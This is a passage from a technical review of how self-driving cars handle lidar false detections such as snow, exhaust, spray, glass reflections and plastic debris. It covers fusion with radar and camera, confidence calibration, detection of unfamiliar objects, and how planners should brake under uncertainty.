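The likely reason is that the cars in heavy snow returned more lidar points. Snow makes a car larger and scatters light back to the sensor that glossy paint would have deflected elsewhere. When Yang and Bos removed the airborne snow from the point clouds, average precision improved by 6.72% on the Michigan data and hardly at all on the Canadian data. Falling snow therefore harms detection, at least when it is dense, but the snow on the cars more than offset that harm.

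Yang and Bos tested only cars, so pedestrians might not benefit in the same way. Their results also show why a single score is not enough to judge false detections. In the Michigan data, the overall score improved because the detectors found more of the real cars, while the number of false detections rose and fell with the clutter.

### Filters that use the echo

One remedy is to keep the last echo of each lidar pulse instead of the strongest. *Autoware in Construction* (2026) compares the two settings at a dusty construction site. Nearby dust dominated the point cloud when the lidar kept the strongest echo, but switching to the last echo recorded more of the ground and other surfaces beyond the dust. *Multi-Echo Denoising in Adverse Weather* (2023) proposes keeping several echoes from each pulse and letting software choose among them.

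Software can also filter by brightness. In the construction test, the dust returned very weak echoes, while traffic cones and a mannequin behind it still returned strong ones. Ground behind the dust looked as dim as the dust, so the proposed filter sets the ground points aside before removing the remaining dim points.

Piroli and colleagues used both brightness and position to detect vehicle exhaust. Their filter searches within 2 m of the rear of each vehicle for points that are above the ground and have a brightness below 1% of the maximum the lidar can report. It stores the locations of detected exhaust for 150 scans, or 7.5 seconds, so that it can still detect a cloud that has drifted away from the vehicle. On their own recordings, the filter found 75% of the exhaust points, and 92% of the points it flagged were exhaust.

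That test used hand-drawn boxes to locate the vehicles. With hand-drawn boxes on the DENSE scans, which are too far apart in time for the memory to work, the filter found 37% of the exhaust points. With boxes from a detector, as in a moving car, it found 26% to 30%, and up to a quarter of the points it flagged were not exhaust.

The plastic sheet would probably get through this filter. It hangs above the ground like exhaust, but white plastic reflects far more than 1% of the light. If the sheet is opaque, it also blocks the pulse completely, so the lidar receives no second echo from behind it and detects a solid surface, as it would with a person.

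A more ambitious approach uses the shape of the returning pulse. Most lidars keep only the distance and intensity of each echo. In *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) modified a lidar to record the returning light in steps of about one nanosecond, or 15 cm of distance. They were studying reflections in glass, which can make a person appear to stand behind a window. They compared the echoes with a detailed 3D map of each place and labelled an echo a ghost if it lay beyond the glass where the map had no surface. This gave them 24,412 labelled frames from ten scenes for training and testing a filter.

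In a separate test of 102 frames, a standard detector labelled 67.9% of the ghosts as pedestrians when the lidar kept the three strongest echoes. With the new filter, the rate fell to 1.34%. This is the largest measured improvement among these studies, but the test was small, and the rate covers only ghosts, so it doesn't measure how many real people the filter removed. The researchers worked in clear weather and left rain and fog for future work.

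Pulse shape may also help with airborne matter. A patent application, *Methods and Apparatus for Characterizing Point Cloud Data for Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2023), describes the echo of a raindrop as lower and wider than that of a solid object. It proposes marking points with such echoes as "drivable" but does not report a road test.

### Waiting for more frames

Airborne matter also moves differently from solid objects. According to the patent application, a raindrop moves an estimated 10 cm between lidar sweeps, and something whose shape changes quickly may be precipitation. A tumbling sheet also changes shape quickly, so this clue might work where brightness fails. But acting on it could be dangerous, because the loose edges of a sheet wrapped around a board will flap just as much, and the software shouldn't mark that object as drivable.

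A tracker can also use several frames to estimate whether an object exists. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* describes a test in which shaking a roadside lidar to imitate wind made the software mistake vegetation for two cars and a motorcycle. The average existence probability stayed below 35% for these three false tracks and above 50% for every real object. A cut-off between the two would have removed all three errors without removing any real object, though three false tracks are a small sample for choosing one. It wouldn't remove the plastic sheet, which is a real object and should have a high existence probability.

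### Checking the lidar against radar

Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions*, tested two remedies for spray. The first was a neural network that removes spray points before detection. The second was a simple rule that widens the box around each lidar detection by a metre and deletes the detection if the box contains no radar echo. The recordings came from a wet test road with one other vehicle. The same group had already labelled the points in 16,565 scenes from that road by hand (*Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data*, 2023). The new test needed boxes around the vehicles, so they generated boxes in 4,665 scenes with another detector and a tracker, and used the hand labels to discard those that didn't contain a vehicle.

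Three lidar detectors had an average precision of 63.8% without either remedy. The spray filter raised it to 69.5%, the radar rule to 81.6%, and both together to 84.1%. But these detectors had been trained on data from a different car with a differently mounted lidar. After a little extra training that included 112 spray-free scans from the test car, they scored 88.8% without the remedies and 92.3% with both. Much of the original 20.3-point gain therefore probably came from correcting errors unrelated to spray.

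One filter, designed for snow, lowered the retrained detectors' score on spray from 88.8% to 79.7%. Snow gathers densely around the sensor, while spray forms scattered clusters farther away. A car would therefore need to identify what is in the air before choosing a filter, or use one that works for several kinds of matter.

The radar rule would probably delete a plastic sheet, because radar passes through thin, dry plastic so easily that carmakers mount radars behind plastic bumpers. However, a pedestrian reflects much less radar than a car does, and Piroli and colleagues tested the rule on a single vehicle, so their result can't show how many pedestrians it would delete. *SemanticSpray++* (2024), a later dataset with several kinds of sensor data, builds on the same wet-road recordings.

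### Checking the lidar against the camera

*VaLID* (Vats, Nizam and Davis, 2024) used a camera to check lidar detections. For each box from the lidar detector, the software looks for a camera box that overlaps it by at least 50%, measured as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A small neural network then receives both boxes, their confidence scores and the amount of overlap. If no camera box matches, it receives zeros instead.

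The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which determines whether the software keeps the lidar detection. If it does, it multiplies the lidar's confidence score by that number. VaLID can't add an object that the lidar detector missed. To avoid discarding real objects, the researchers penalized rejecting a correct detection ten times as heavily in training as accepting a false one.

The VaLID experiments used KITTI images, with the dataset's official bounding boxes as ground truth. The table gives results for cars in the hardest set, which includes distant and partly hidden cars. PV-RCNN and TED are lidar detectors, and the others are camera detectors.

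| Lidar detector | Camera detectors | False detections, before and after | Real cars found, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | YOLO-NAS and Grounding DINO | 3,620 → 887 | 5,364 → 5,266 |
| TED | YOLO-NAS | 1,848 → 1,028 | 5,425 → 5,380 |
| TED | MonoDETR | 1,848 → 599 | 5,425 → 5,210 |

With PV-RCNN, VaLID removed 2,733 false detections and 98 real cars, or about 28 false detections for each real car. With TED and MonoDETR, it removed only about six false detections for each real car. Vats and colleagues report that false detections fell by an average of 63.9% across all the combinations they tried.

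Some of these false detections may have been real cars. A lidar box counted as correct only if it overlapped the official box by at least 70%, so a box that was too long or slightly out of place counted as false. Deleting such a box would improve the score but could remove a real obstacle from the world model.

For pedestrians, Vats and colleagues report only average precision, which rose from 57.0% to 60.4% at moderate difficulty with PV-RCNN and two camera detectors. This score doesn't show how many real pedestrians VaLID rejected.

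### A pedestrian the camera misses

The earlier example with two detectors gives a rough idea of what could happen. In it, 100 of 1,000 upright, person-sized things in the lane are pedestrians and 900 are debris. Each detector labels 90% of the pedestrians and 10% of the debris as "pedestrian", and the two detectors' errors are independent. The lidar's detector reports 180 pedestrians, of which 90 are real. The camera's detector confirms 81 of the real ones and 9 of the false ones.

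That leaves 90 unconfirmed detections, of which 81 are debris and 9 are people. If the car deleted them all, it would avoid 81 needless reactions but ignore nine pedestrians whom its lidar had correctly detected. This might improve average precision, but on a road it would do far more harm than good unless braking for debris were nearly as dangerous as hitting a person.

VaLID's training makes it more cautious than that. The training penalizes rejecting a real object ten times as heavily as keeping a false one, so with a cut-off of 0.5 for the network's output, the best policy is to keep any detection with more than about a 9% chance of being real. In the example the chance is 10%, so VaLID would narrowly keep the nine pedestrians. But the network's output would ideally be about 0.53, which would reduce a lidar score of 0.8 to 0.42. If the planner ignored every detection scoring below 0.5,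 the car would still fail to brake for the pedestrians.

With a better camera, fewer pedestrians would depend on the lidar alone, but the software could be more likely to reject those who do. Suppose the camera's detector misses 2% of pedestrians instead of 10%. Then only about two of the 90 pedestrians detected by the lidar go unconfirmed, along with the same 81 pieces of debris. The chance that an unconfirmed detection is a real pedestrian drops to about 2%, and VaLID would reject it.

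These figures are illustrative, and a real network could use the size and position of the lidar box to do better. But camera misses also depend on conditions. In stationary tests by Walz and colleagues, with a spraying car 10 m ahead and the wipers on, the camera detector's average precision was 70.9% by day, 29.4% at night, and 3.6% at night with the car's brake lights on. The detector for the self-cleaning lidar scored at least 96% in spray by the same overlap standard. A camera check would therefore probably have rejected a real car that the lidar had found, in the same conditions that produce lidar ghosts.

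### Deliberate deception

Researchers have also deliberately made lidars report nonexistent objects and miss real ones. Adding a camera did not always prevent these errors. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) hid real objects from a lidar, and the detection rates of three camera-lidar fusion models fell by 43% to 76%. The cameras could still record the objects, but the fusion models depended too heavily on the lidar to make full use of the images.

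*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) presents a method for restoring a point cloud after deliberate interference, but states that the method may introduce ghost objects. The researchers had not validated it in actual driving. Experiments with deliberate interference can reveal weaknesses in fusion software, but they don't show how often exhaust or plastic would cause the same failure by accident.

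### The shortage of light debris

No published experiment seems to have driven a lidar-equipped car towards blown leaves or plastic bags and counted the false detections. The closest evidence is the simulated test by Sun and colleagues, in which Apollo ignored a trash bag. Recordings of road debris of any kind are scarce, partly because debris is rare, so collecting them takes a long time, and partly because the recording car has to stop or swerve when it encounters debris. *HazardNet* (2023) gives these reasons for using synthetic debris instead. It also notes that two-thirds of road debris consists of vehicle parts, unsecured cargo and separated trailers, so even a large set of real recordings might contain few plastic sheets.

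Newer datasets are helping. *DriveOSS* (2026) contains recordings from a lidar and six cameras in clear weather, rain and snow. Some of its unfamiliar objects turned up during ordinary driving, and the researchers placed others on or beside the road. *HighwayVerse* (2026), a collection of highway problems, has 1,434 cases of road debris, all under one label, so readers can't tell from the counts how many were light enough to drive through or how many looked like a person.

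Even a dataset with hundreds of upright plastic sheets couldn't fully show how false detections affect driving, because a recording doesn't change when the software makes a mistake. If a detector produces a false detection in one frame, a tracker might discard it before the planner reacts, or the car might brake and its sensors record the plume from a different distance in the next frame. Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation*, encountered this difficulty when they tested complete vehicles with dirty or damaged sensors. A driver assistance feature might shut down, work less well or continue as before, depending on how the vehicle processed the data and how much its sensors overlapped.

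## Experiments on whether a detector's confidence can be trusted

If a detector outputs "pedestrian, 0.9" for the plastic sheet, the planner can treat the score as a 90% probability only if such detections are right about nine times in ten. Training a network to find objects doesn't ensure this, and many detectors are overconfident even before fusion, which can inflate the confidence further.

### Measuring calibration

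To measure calibration, researchers run a detector on labelled recordings, group its detections by score, and compare the average score in each group with the fraction that were right. Here is an invented example with 400 detections:

| Average score | Detections | Correct | Fraction correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0 |

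The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each group:

(100/400) × 0.20 + (100/400) × 0.05 + (200/400) × 0 = 0.0625, or about 6%

That looks small, but the detector is badly overconfident in the top group, which is the one most likely to make a car brake.

A detector can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident about a rare kind of object. Suppose 1,000 detections score 0.9 and 900 of them are right. The detector is perfectly calibrated at that score, even if five of its 100 mistakes are plastic sheets labelled as pedestrians and it has never labelled a sheet correctly. For sheets, the correct score would be 0.

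A detector can be well calibrated and still give uninformative scores. If half of its detections are real and it scores every one 0.5, its calibration error is zero, but the planner can't use the scores to tell real objects from false detections.

A low overall calibration error can hide a large error for one class. In *Invascal*, Turacan, Reichert and colleagues (2026) tested networks that label each lidar point separately. On one dataset, recorded on rainy rural roads, a network had an overall calibration error of 4.8%, but its error for the class "person" was 62.9%. People probably account for very few of the points on a country road, so they hardly affect the overall error. The researchers' own method reduced the overall error to 2.8%, but the error for people was still 54.2%, too high for a planner to make much use of the score.

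### Noisy data and lack of experience

Lou and colleagues divide a detector's uncertainty into data uncertainty, which comes from noise in the sensors or surroundings, and model uncertainty, which reflects the limits of what the network has learned and shrinks with more training data.

The plastic sheet can cause both kinds of doubt. At 150 m, the finer lidar described earlier records only about three columns of points on it, and a person would look much the same. That doubt should fade as the car approaches. But if the training data contained nothing like the sheet, the network still has no good basis for a label at 15 m, even with about 28 columns of points.

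An ordinary score mixes the two kinds of doubt. To separate them, Turacan and colleagues give their network two outputs. One ranks the possible labels, and the other estimates how much evidence supports the ranking. Suppose there are three labels and the ranking gives "pedestrian" 90%. The software starts with one unit of evidence for each label, then divides the estimated evidence among them according to the ranking. With 30 units of estimated evidence, the probability of a pedestrian is (1 + 27)/33, or 85%. With one unit, it is (1 + 0.9)/4, or 48%. "Pedestrian" is the top label in both cases, but its probability is much lower when there is little evidence.

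The evidence output is trained to be high where the ranking favours the correct label and low where it doesn't, so it learns from mistakes on familiar classes. Turacan and colleagues leave its use on unfamiliar objects to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the evidence would be low for a plastic sheet.

Their method processes 65 lidar scans per second, compared with 71 for the unmodified network. The older method, which runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off, processed only 3.6 scans per second with 50 runs per scan. That is too slow for a lidar that produces ten scans per second.

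### Asking several times, or asking several networks

The fusion method that Lou and colleagues published in 2023 ran detection ten times per frame and relied on false detections varying more between runs than correct ones. This pattern did not hold for lidar in bad weather, partly because they measured doubt about the label by entropy, which is high for middling probabilities and low for extreme ones. A false detection with a very low score therefore counted as quite certain. They corrected for this by also measuring how far each detection's score and entropy were from those typical of correct detections.

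Entropy has the same weakness when the detector is highly confident. If all ten runs give the sheet a 95% probability of being a pedestrian, the entropy is low and the wrong detection appears reliable.

The best result, the 10.67-point gain, came from a dense-fog test with only 88 scenes. Performance hardly changed in clear weather, and Lou and colleagues reported results only for cars. The repeated runs slowed the camera detector from about 40 frames per second to six. At that rate, a car moving at 20 m/s would travel more than 3 m between frames. The benefit levelled off after five runs, so a faster version might lose little of it.

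Disagreement among different detectors can also serve as a measure of doubt. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used the spread among five camera detectors' scores as a proxy for uncertainty. In their braking test, a car approaching a stop sign passes if the detectors' average score reaches a set threshold while the car still has room to stop. Fog and a low sun impaired detection the most.

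Their formula gives a stopping distance of about 48 m on dry asphalt for a car travelling at 20 m/s with a reaction time of one second. The plastic sheet is 50 m away, so an additional check that takes longer than about a tenth of a second would leave too little room to stop.

Vassilev and colleagues tested only stop signs, and they call unfamiliar objects an open research challenge. All five of their detectors were trained on the same photographs, so they may share mistakes. If they do, a small spread among the detectors would look like certainty even when all five are wrong.

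### Correcting a score for unfamiliarity

A more recent approach lowers a detection's score when the network's internal description of the object is unusual. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PETR, a camera detector, and on a lidar detector based on the SECOND network.

Both detectors describe each candidate object with a list of 256 numbers, called a query. The researchers collected the queries of all correct detections in the training data and, for each class, fitted a statistical model of where those queries lie and how densely they cluster. When the detector finds a new object, the software calculates the density around its query. The higher the density, the more the object resembles things the detector has labelled correctly before.

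The density then adjusts an ordinary calibration method. The simplest such method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. A larger constant gives more moderate probabilities, so the software can learn to increase the constant for unusual objects. If the network gives the plastic sheet a 0.9 probability of being a pedestrian, doubling the constant lowers that to 0.75. No constant, however large, can lower it below 0.5, so the software would still rate the sheet as more likely a pedestrian than not.

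Isotonic regression doesn't have this limit. It replaces each score with the fraction of detections near that score that were correct, and it never assigns a lower probability to a higher score. The density-aware version uses a mix of score and density as its input.

Beemelmanns and colleagues used nuScenes recordings, fitting the corrections on 40% of the validation data and testing them on the other 60%. They changed the conditions with ten artificial disturbances, such as excessive brightness, at three levels of severity. They also trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore. The table gives the calibration error in percent, with a separate isotonic correction for each class and all classes weighted equally.

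| Conditions | Detector | Uncorrected | Ordinary correction | Density-aware correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Camera | 8.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Normal | Lidar | 15.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Ten disturbances | Camera | 13.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Ten disturbances | Lidar | 22.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Boston to Singapore | Camera | 10.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary correction. Density removed more than a quarter of the remaining error in Singapore but made little difference under the disturbances. There, a single correction for all classes left the camera's error at 12.0%, while separate corrections did much better. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that ordinary methods perform almost as badly as no correction under disturbances, but this is true only of the single correction. Density was more useful by a stricter measure that also penalizes poorly placed boxes, lowering the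 lidar's error under the disturbances from 11.1% to 9.3%.

The calculation is quick enough for driving. It took 9 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, and a simpler version that was nearly as accurate took 0.6 milliseconds. Repeated runs did worse here than no correction, partly because the software had to merge the boxes from different runs and sometimes merged the boxes of neighbouring objects.

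Beemelmanns and colleagues tested detectors on ten known classes under unfamiliar conditions, not on unfamiliar kinds of object. The density method also depends on the detector's description of each object. If the network represents the sheet only as a tall, narrow, moving shape, the sheet's query may lie among those of real pedestrians. The density would then be high, and the correction would leave the score unchanged.

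### Recognizing an unfamiliar object

Bogdoll (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tried to detect unfamiliar objects directly. He trained a network on unlabelled camera and lidar data to represent normal driving, so that software could pick out whatever departs from it. This avoids having to list every strange object in advance, but not everything unusual is dangerous. Bogdoll also compared two lidar networks that had learned the same task in different ways and looked for disagreements between them. On real recordings, the disagreements revealed failures most often in seemingly normal situations, so an alarm that responds only to unusual things would probably miss many of them.

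Training or testing a detector to use the "unknown" label requires examples of unknown objects. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) inserted computer models of objects into real lidar scans, within 50 m of the sensor. It used resized models of bookshelves, dressers and wardrobes to imitate debris. These rigid shapes are poor substitutes for plastic that folds and tumbles. Inserted points may also differ in brightness from the real points around them, and a network could learn to spot that difference instead of the object. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) avoids this problem with a lidar dataset of real objects placed on real roads.

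A detector that has a catch-all class may still fail to use it. Turacan and colleagues show a scene in which the correct label for one object was "other vehicle", a class for vehicles that fit no other label. None of the five networks they compared chose it, and two labelled the object a motorcycle with little uncertainty. This is a single example, but the error is the same kind as labelling a plastic sheet a pedestrian.

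A third option is to detect whether space is occupied without labeling what occupies it. The software divides the area around the car into cells. A cell is probably empty if laser pulses pass through it and probably occupied if they return from it. This method can find obstacles that the detector has no label for. It also keeps the car from predicting that the sheet will walk like a pedestrian. But the sheet occupies cells just as a board would, so a car that brakes for every occupied cell will still brake for the sheet.

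### Replacing the label with a measure of harm

Taha, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting What Matters*, replaced all the usual classes with two, "harmful" and "harmless". They define a danger zone in front of the car that is about as wide as a lane and turns with the steering. Its length in metres is a fixed minimum plus twice the car's speed in metres per second. An object is harmful if enough of its base lies inside the zone. At 20 m/s, the plastic sheet would therefore be classed as harmful once the car came within 40 m plus the fixed minimum.

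The researchers modified BEVFusion, the mid-level fusion network, to use the car's speed and steering angle along with data from a front camera and a lidar. They trained it on about 34,000 samples from the driving simulator CARLA. The test set had 6,351 samples and included 11 kinds of object that the network had not been trained on, such as shopping bags, cardboard boxes, barrels and hay bales.

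For harmful objects, average precision was 0.74 for familiar kinds and 0.71 for unfamiliar ones. For harmless objects, it was 0.88 and 0.73. The network therefore handled unfamiliar objects fairly well, at least in simulation, but these figures leave out detections that matched no object. When the researchers counted those detections against the unfamiliar objects, average precision fell to 0.65 for harmful objects and 0.35 for harmless ones. The network most often confused the two classes by calling an object harmful one or two frames (up to 0.6 seconds) too early.

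"Harm" here depends only on position. A shopping bag in the lane counts as just as harmful as a barrel, so a car that brakes for harmful objects will, by design, brake for the bag. Taha and colleagues describe the definition as a simplified first step and acknowledge that real harm also depends on what the object is. Once software has located an object, it can use simple geometry to check whether the object is in the danger zone. Their experiment adds evidence that a network can locate unfamiliar objects when it doesn't have to name them. That should reduce misses, but it does little to prevent needless braking.

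### Judging an odd object by reasoning

A human driver who isn't sure what is in the road can use other clues, such as what the cars ahead are doing. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that let simulated cars in CARLA do the same. If several cars change lanes in the same place and no intersection explains it, the software infers that something is blocking the lane. It uses similar rules to infer a red light from how other traffic behaves.

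In one experiment, a stopped vehicle blocked the road. The vision system alone detected it in 23% to 93% of frames, depending on the recording, and adding the rules raised this to 100%. But every frame contained an obstruction and other cars always changed lanes, so a program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100%.

A second, more informative experiment used animals that had not appeared in the training data as obstacles. The vision system identified none of them. To save computation, the software applied the rules only when the network's estimated model uncertainty passed a threshold. The software found 29% of the animal cases in one simulated town and 33% in another, with no false alarms. Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the misses to the uncertainty estimate, which did not always trigger the rules when it should have.

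The paper gives no running times, but the rules depend on patterns over a 20-second window, and the car will reach the plastic sheet in 2.5 seconds. The experiments included no debris, and the obstacle rules only add missing objects, so they can't remove a false pedestrian. In principle, the same reasoning could work the other way, since a car driving straight through a supposed obstacle is good evidence that nothing solid is there, but that wouldn't help with a sheet that blows into the lane after the last car has passed.

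Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, could draw on much broader knowledge of what plastic sheeting is and how it behaves. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that pairs a fast network, which combines camera, lidar and radar data, with a slower vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for example, the slower model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is clear.

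In August 2026, Waymo wrote that such models are good at high-level reasoning but are too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own. The delay matters less for a burning vehicle, which will still be there several seconds later, but an answer about the plastic sheet might well come after the car has braked. Neither publication gives a response time or any results for debris. Waymo does use large models to train smaller ones that can run in the car, so a slow model's knowledge of plastic sheeting could still be useful if the smaller model learned it before the drive.

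Waymo has also released a test that includes debris. Its dataset, described in *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), contains 4,021 rare driving situations selected by software and human reviewers. Foreign object debris is one of the three largest of its 11 categories. Human raters scored possible five-second paths for the car on a scale from 0 to 10, and a driving model does well if its path resembles the ones they preferred. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), models that also use language performed less consistently on this dataset than models that go straight from images to driving.

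We can't tell from the dataset how such models would handle the plastic sheet. Its debris category covers rare objects such as animals and furniture, so a high score in that category might come from things a car should avoid. The dataset also contains only camera images.

### Will the rare cases ever run out?

Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that collecting examples won't solve the problem. There are so many kinds of rare event, he writes, that the total risk remains large even though each one is very unlikely. Many are also new combinations of ordinary things. A person with a hand on a stop sign's pole might be a pedestrian waiting to cross or a construction worker holding the sign, and the car should respond differently to each.

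Using Waymo's selection process on a sample of 6.4 million miles, Xu and colleagues found that about 0.03% of the driving met their standard for a rare situation. At that rate, a fleet that drives a million miles a week would cover about 300 such miles each week, and some of them would involve something new.

Koopman partly accepts the argument that a car doesn't need to recognize everything as long as it can tell when it has failed to. He considers remote human assistants essential for rare cases, and his first condition for relying on them is that the car can detect when it needs help. But he also writes that machine learning tends to be overconfident in exactly these cases, and that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand the scene. With the plastic sheet 2.5 seconds away, the car would have to act while uncertain, before an assistant could help.

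The experiments give the most support for trusting a detector's confidence when familiar objects appear in changed conditions. Beemelmanns and colleagues reduced calibration errors of 13% and 22.5% to about 7%, with a method fast enough to use while driving. The evidence is much weaker for new kinds of object. The animal experiment by Kimbrell and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, and combining uncertainty with rules caught only about a third of the cases. Koopman's combinations of ordinary things, such as a person and a stop sign, may be harder still, because a method that checks each object separately would classify both as familiar.

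Lowering the threshold for doubt would flag more unfamiliar objects, but also more ordinary ones. Suppose that one detection in 1,000 is of an unfamiliar object, and that an alarm catches 90% of these but also goes off for 1% of ordinary objects. Among 100,000 detections, it would flag 90 unfamiliar objects and 999 ordinary ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be correct. If the car slowed sharply for every alarm, the system could cause more needless braking than it prevented.

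Even a perfect alarm would show only that the label "pedestrian" is unreliable. The object could still be a person in an unusual costume, a loose sheet of plastic, or a sheet wrapped around a board.

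## How a planner can act under doubt about what is there

The planner has to choose a speed even when an object's label is in doubt. The most probable label is a poor guide, because a 5% chance of hitting a pedestrian matters more than a 50% chance of hitting an empty bag. The right response also depends on whether another car is close behind.

### A threshold for hard braking

Suppose the planner has only two options, braking hard and carrying on, and that braking always prevents the collision. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a pedestrian, C_hit the cost of hitting a pedestrian, and C_false the cost of a hard stop that turns out to be unnecessary. Carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × C_hit, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false. Braking is therefore cheaper when

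p > C_false / (C_false + C_hit)

If C_hit is 1,000 and an unneeded stop has a weight of 1, perhaps because the road is empty and the passengers only get a jolt, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If an unneeded stop has a weight of 20 because another car is close behind, the threshold rises to 20/1,020, or about 2%. These weights are only illustrative, and choosing them is partly a moral judgement.

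Thresholds this low make false alarms common. Of the objects with exactly a 2% chance of being a pedestrian, 49 in 50 are something else, and the car brakes hard for all of them. In the earlier example, one in ten upright, person-sized things in the lane was a pedestrian, so the car should brake before it has any detector output. If one detector then outputs "debris", the probability falls to 1.2%, which is below the 2% threshold but well above the 0.1% one. If two independent detectors both output "debris", the probability is 0.14%, and a car with the 0.1% threshold still brakes.

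The rule takes almost no computing because it requires only one comparison per object. But it needs probabilities accurate to a fraction of a percentage point, and even the corrected scores in the tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues were not that accurate. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for better data.

### How long the car can wait

A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 6 m if its brakes take 0.3 s to respond, then another 29 m if they slow it at 7 m/s², so it needs about 35 m to stop. If the sheet is 50 m ahead, the car can hold its speed for the other 15 m, or about 0.75 s, and still stop in time. At ten frames a second, it records seven more frames of the sheet before it has to brake.

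Braking gently gives the car more time to decide. If it slows at 3 m/s² during those 0.75 s, its speed falls to 17.75 m/s and it could still stop with about 8 m to spare. Holding that speed would give it another 0.45 s before it had to decide. If it keeps braking gently instead, it can delay the decision until about 1.7 s after it first detected the sheet.

The driver 20 m behind has less room. Suppose the car brakes hard at once and that driver starts braking equally hard 1.5 s after the car's brakes take hold. When the driver starts braking, the gap has shrunk to 12 m and the driver is going 10.5 m/s faster than the car. Both then slow at the same rate, so the difference in speed stays the same until they collide. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking at about 3.5 m/s².

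| What the car does | If the object is a pedestrian | The driver behind |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard at once | Stops with 15 m to spare | Hits the car at 10.5 m/s |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² throughout | Hits the pedestrian at 10 m/s | No collision |
| Brakes at 3 m/s² for 0.75 s, then hard | Stops with 8 m to spare | Stops 3 m short, after reacting to the first brake lights |

The last option looks best, but it relies on the driver behind braking hard in response to the self-driving car's gentle braking. If that driver waits for the hard braking and then takes 1.5 s to react, the collision happens at about 13 m/s. This is worse than if the self-driving car had braked hard from the start, because the gap was already shrinking. A planner that can detect the car behind should therefore raise C_false when that car is close or doesn't seem to be slowing.

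### Weighting an object by its probability

Many planners choose a path and speed by minimizing a sum of penalties, such as those for lost time, abrupt steering and closeness to other objects. A simple way to account for doubt is to multiply each object's penalty by the probability that the object exists, so an object that is 10% likely to exist adds a tenth of the penalty it would if it were certain. This takes one extra multiplication per object, and the planner still computes a single plan.

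The planner's result depends on the existence probability it receives. Gies, Posselt and colleagues (2020), in *Extended Existence Probability Using Digital Maps for Object Verification*, improved that estimate by checking each tracked object against a digital map, which removed false detections while keeping real objects. A map wouldn't help much with the plastic sheet, because a pedestrian could be standing in the same place. Since the sheet exists, the planner should also multiply its existence probability by the probability that it is something to avoid. If that second probability is 10%, the sheet's weight is about 0.1.

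Weighting both possibilities in a single plan can also lead the planner to choose steady braking at 3 m/s². The car would then slow unnecessarily for plastic but still hit a person at 10 m/s. Gentle braking makes sense only as the start of a plan that can still end in a full stop.

### Plans that branch

A contingency plan has a shared first part and separate continuations for different possible states of the world. In *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, Taş and Stiller (2020) apply this idea to objects that may not exist. They point out that planners usually treat all detected objects alike, so the car brakes or swerves for a phantom even when its existence probability is low. Later sensor data often rules out the phantom within half a second, and the car then abandons the manoeuvre.

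Their planner takes advantage of the fact that a car never carries out most of what it plans. It replans at short, regular intervals, and only the piece of each plan that falls before the next update reaches the brakes and steering. Taş and Stiller's planner therefore computes two continuations, one that passes as if the road were clear and one that yields to the object, and requires them to be identical for that first piece. It minimizes

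w_A × (cost of passing) + w_B × (cost of yielding)

If the object probably doesn't exist, the shared piece is close to normal driving, and as the probability rises it becomes more like the start of a stop. The weights combine the existence probability *p* with the detector's error rates:

w_A = (1 − p) × (true negative rate) + p × (false positive rate)

w_B = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false negative rate)

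With *p* at 10% and a detector that is wrong 10% of the time in both directions, yielding gets a weight of 0.18 and passing 0.82. The existence probability should already allow for the detector's errors, and if it does, this formula counts them twice.

The weights affect only comfort. A separate rule requires that after the shared piece, the car can still brake to a full stop before the nearest position the object might occupy, whatever the object's probability. With the plastic sheet, the planner can follow the weighted plan for the first 15 m. If the sheet is still in the world model when the car is 35 m away, the car must brake hard, even if the sheet's probability is only 1%. The method therefore gives the perception software time to remove a phantom, but it doesn't prevent hard braking for a real object, which stays in the world model unless the software is also allowed to remove harmless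 objects.

Planning both continuations together doubles the number of variables the planner must optimize and breaks a simple structure in the equations that makes a single plan quick to compute. Taş and Stiller also hold the existence probability constant throughout the plan. Their paper describes the method but reports no experiment.

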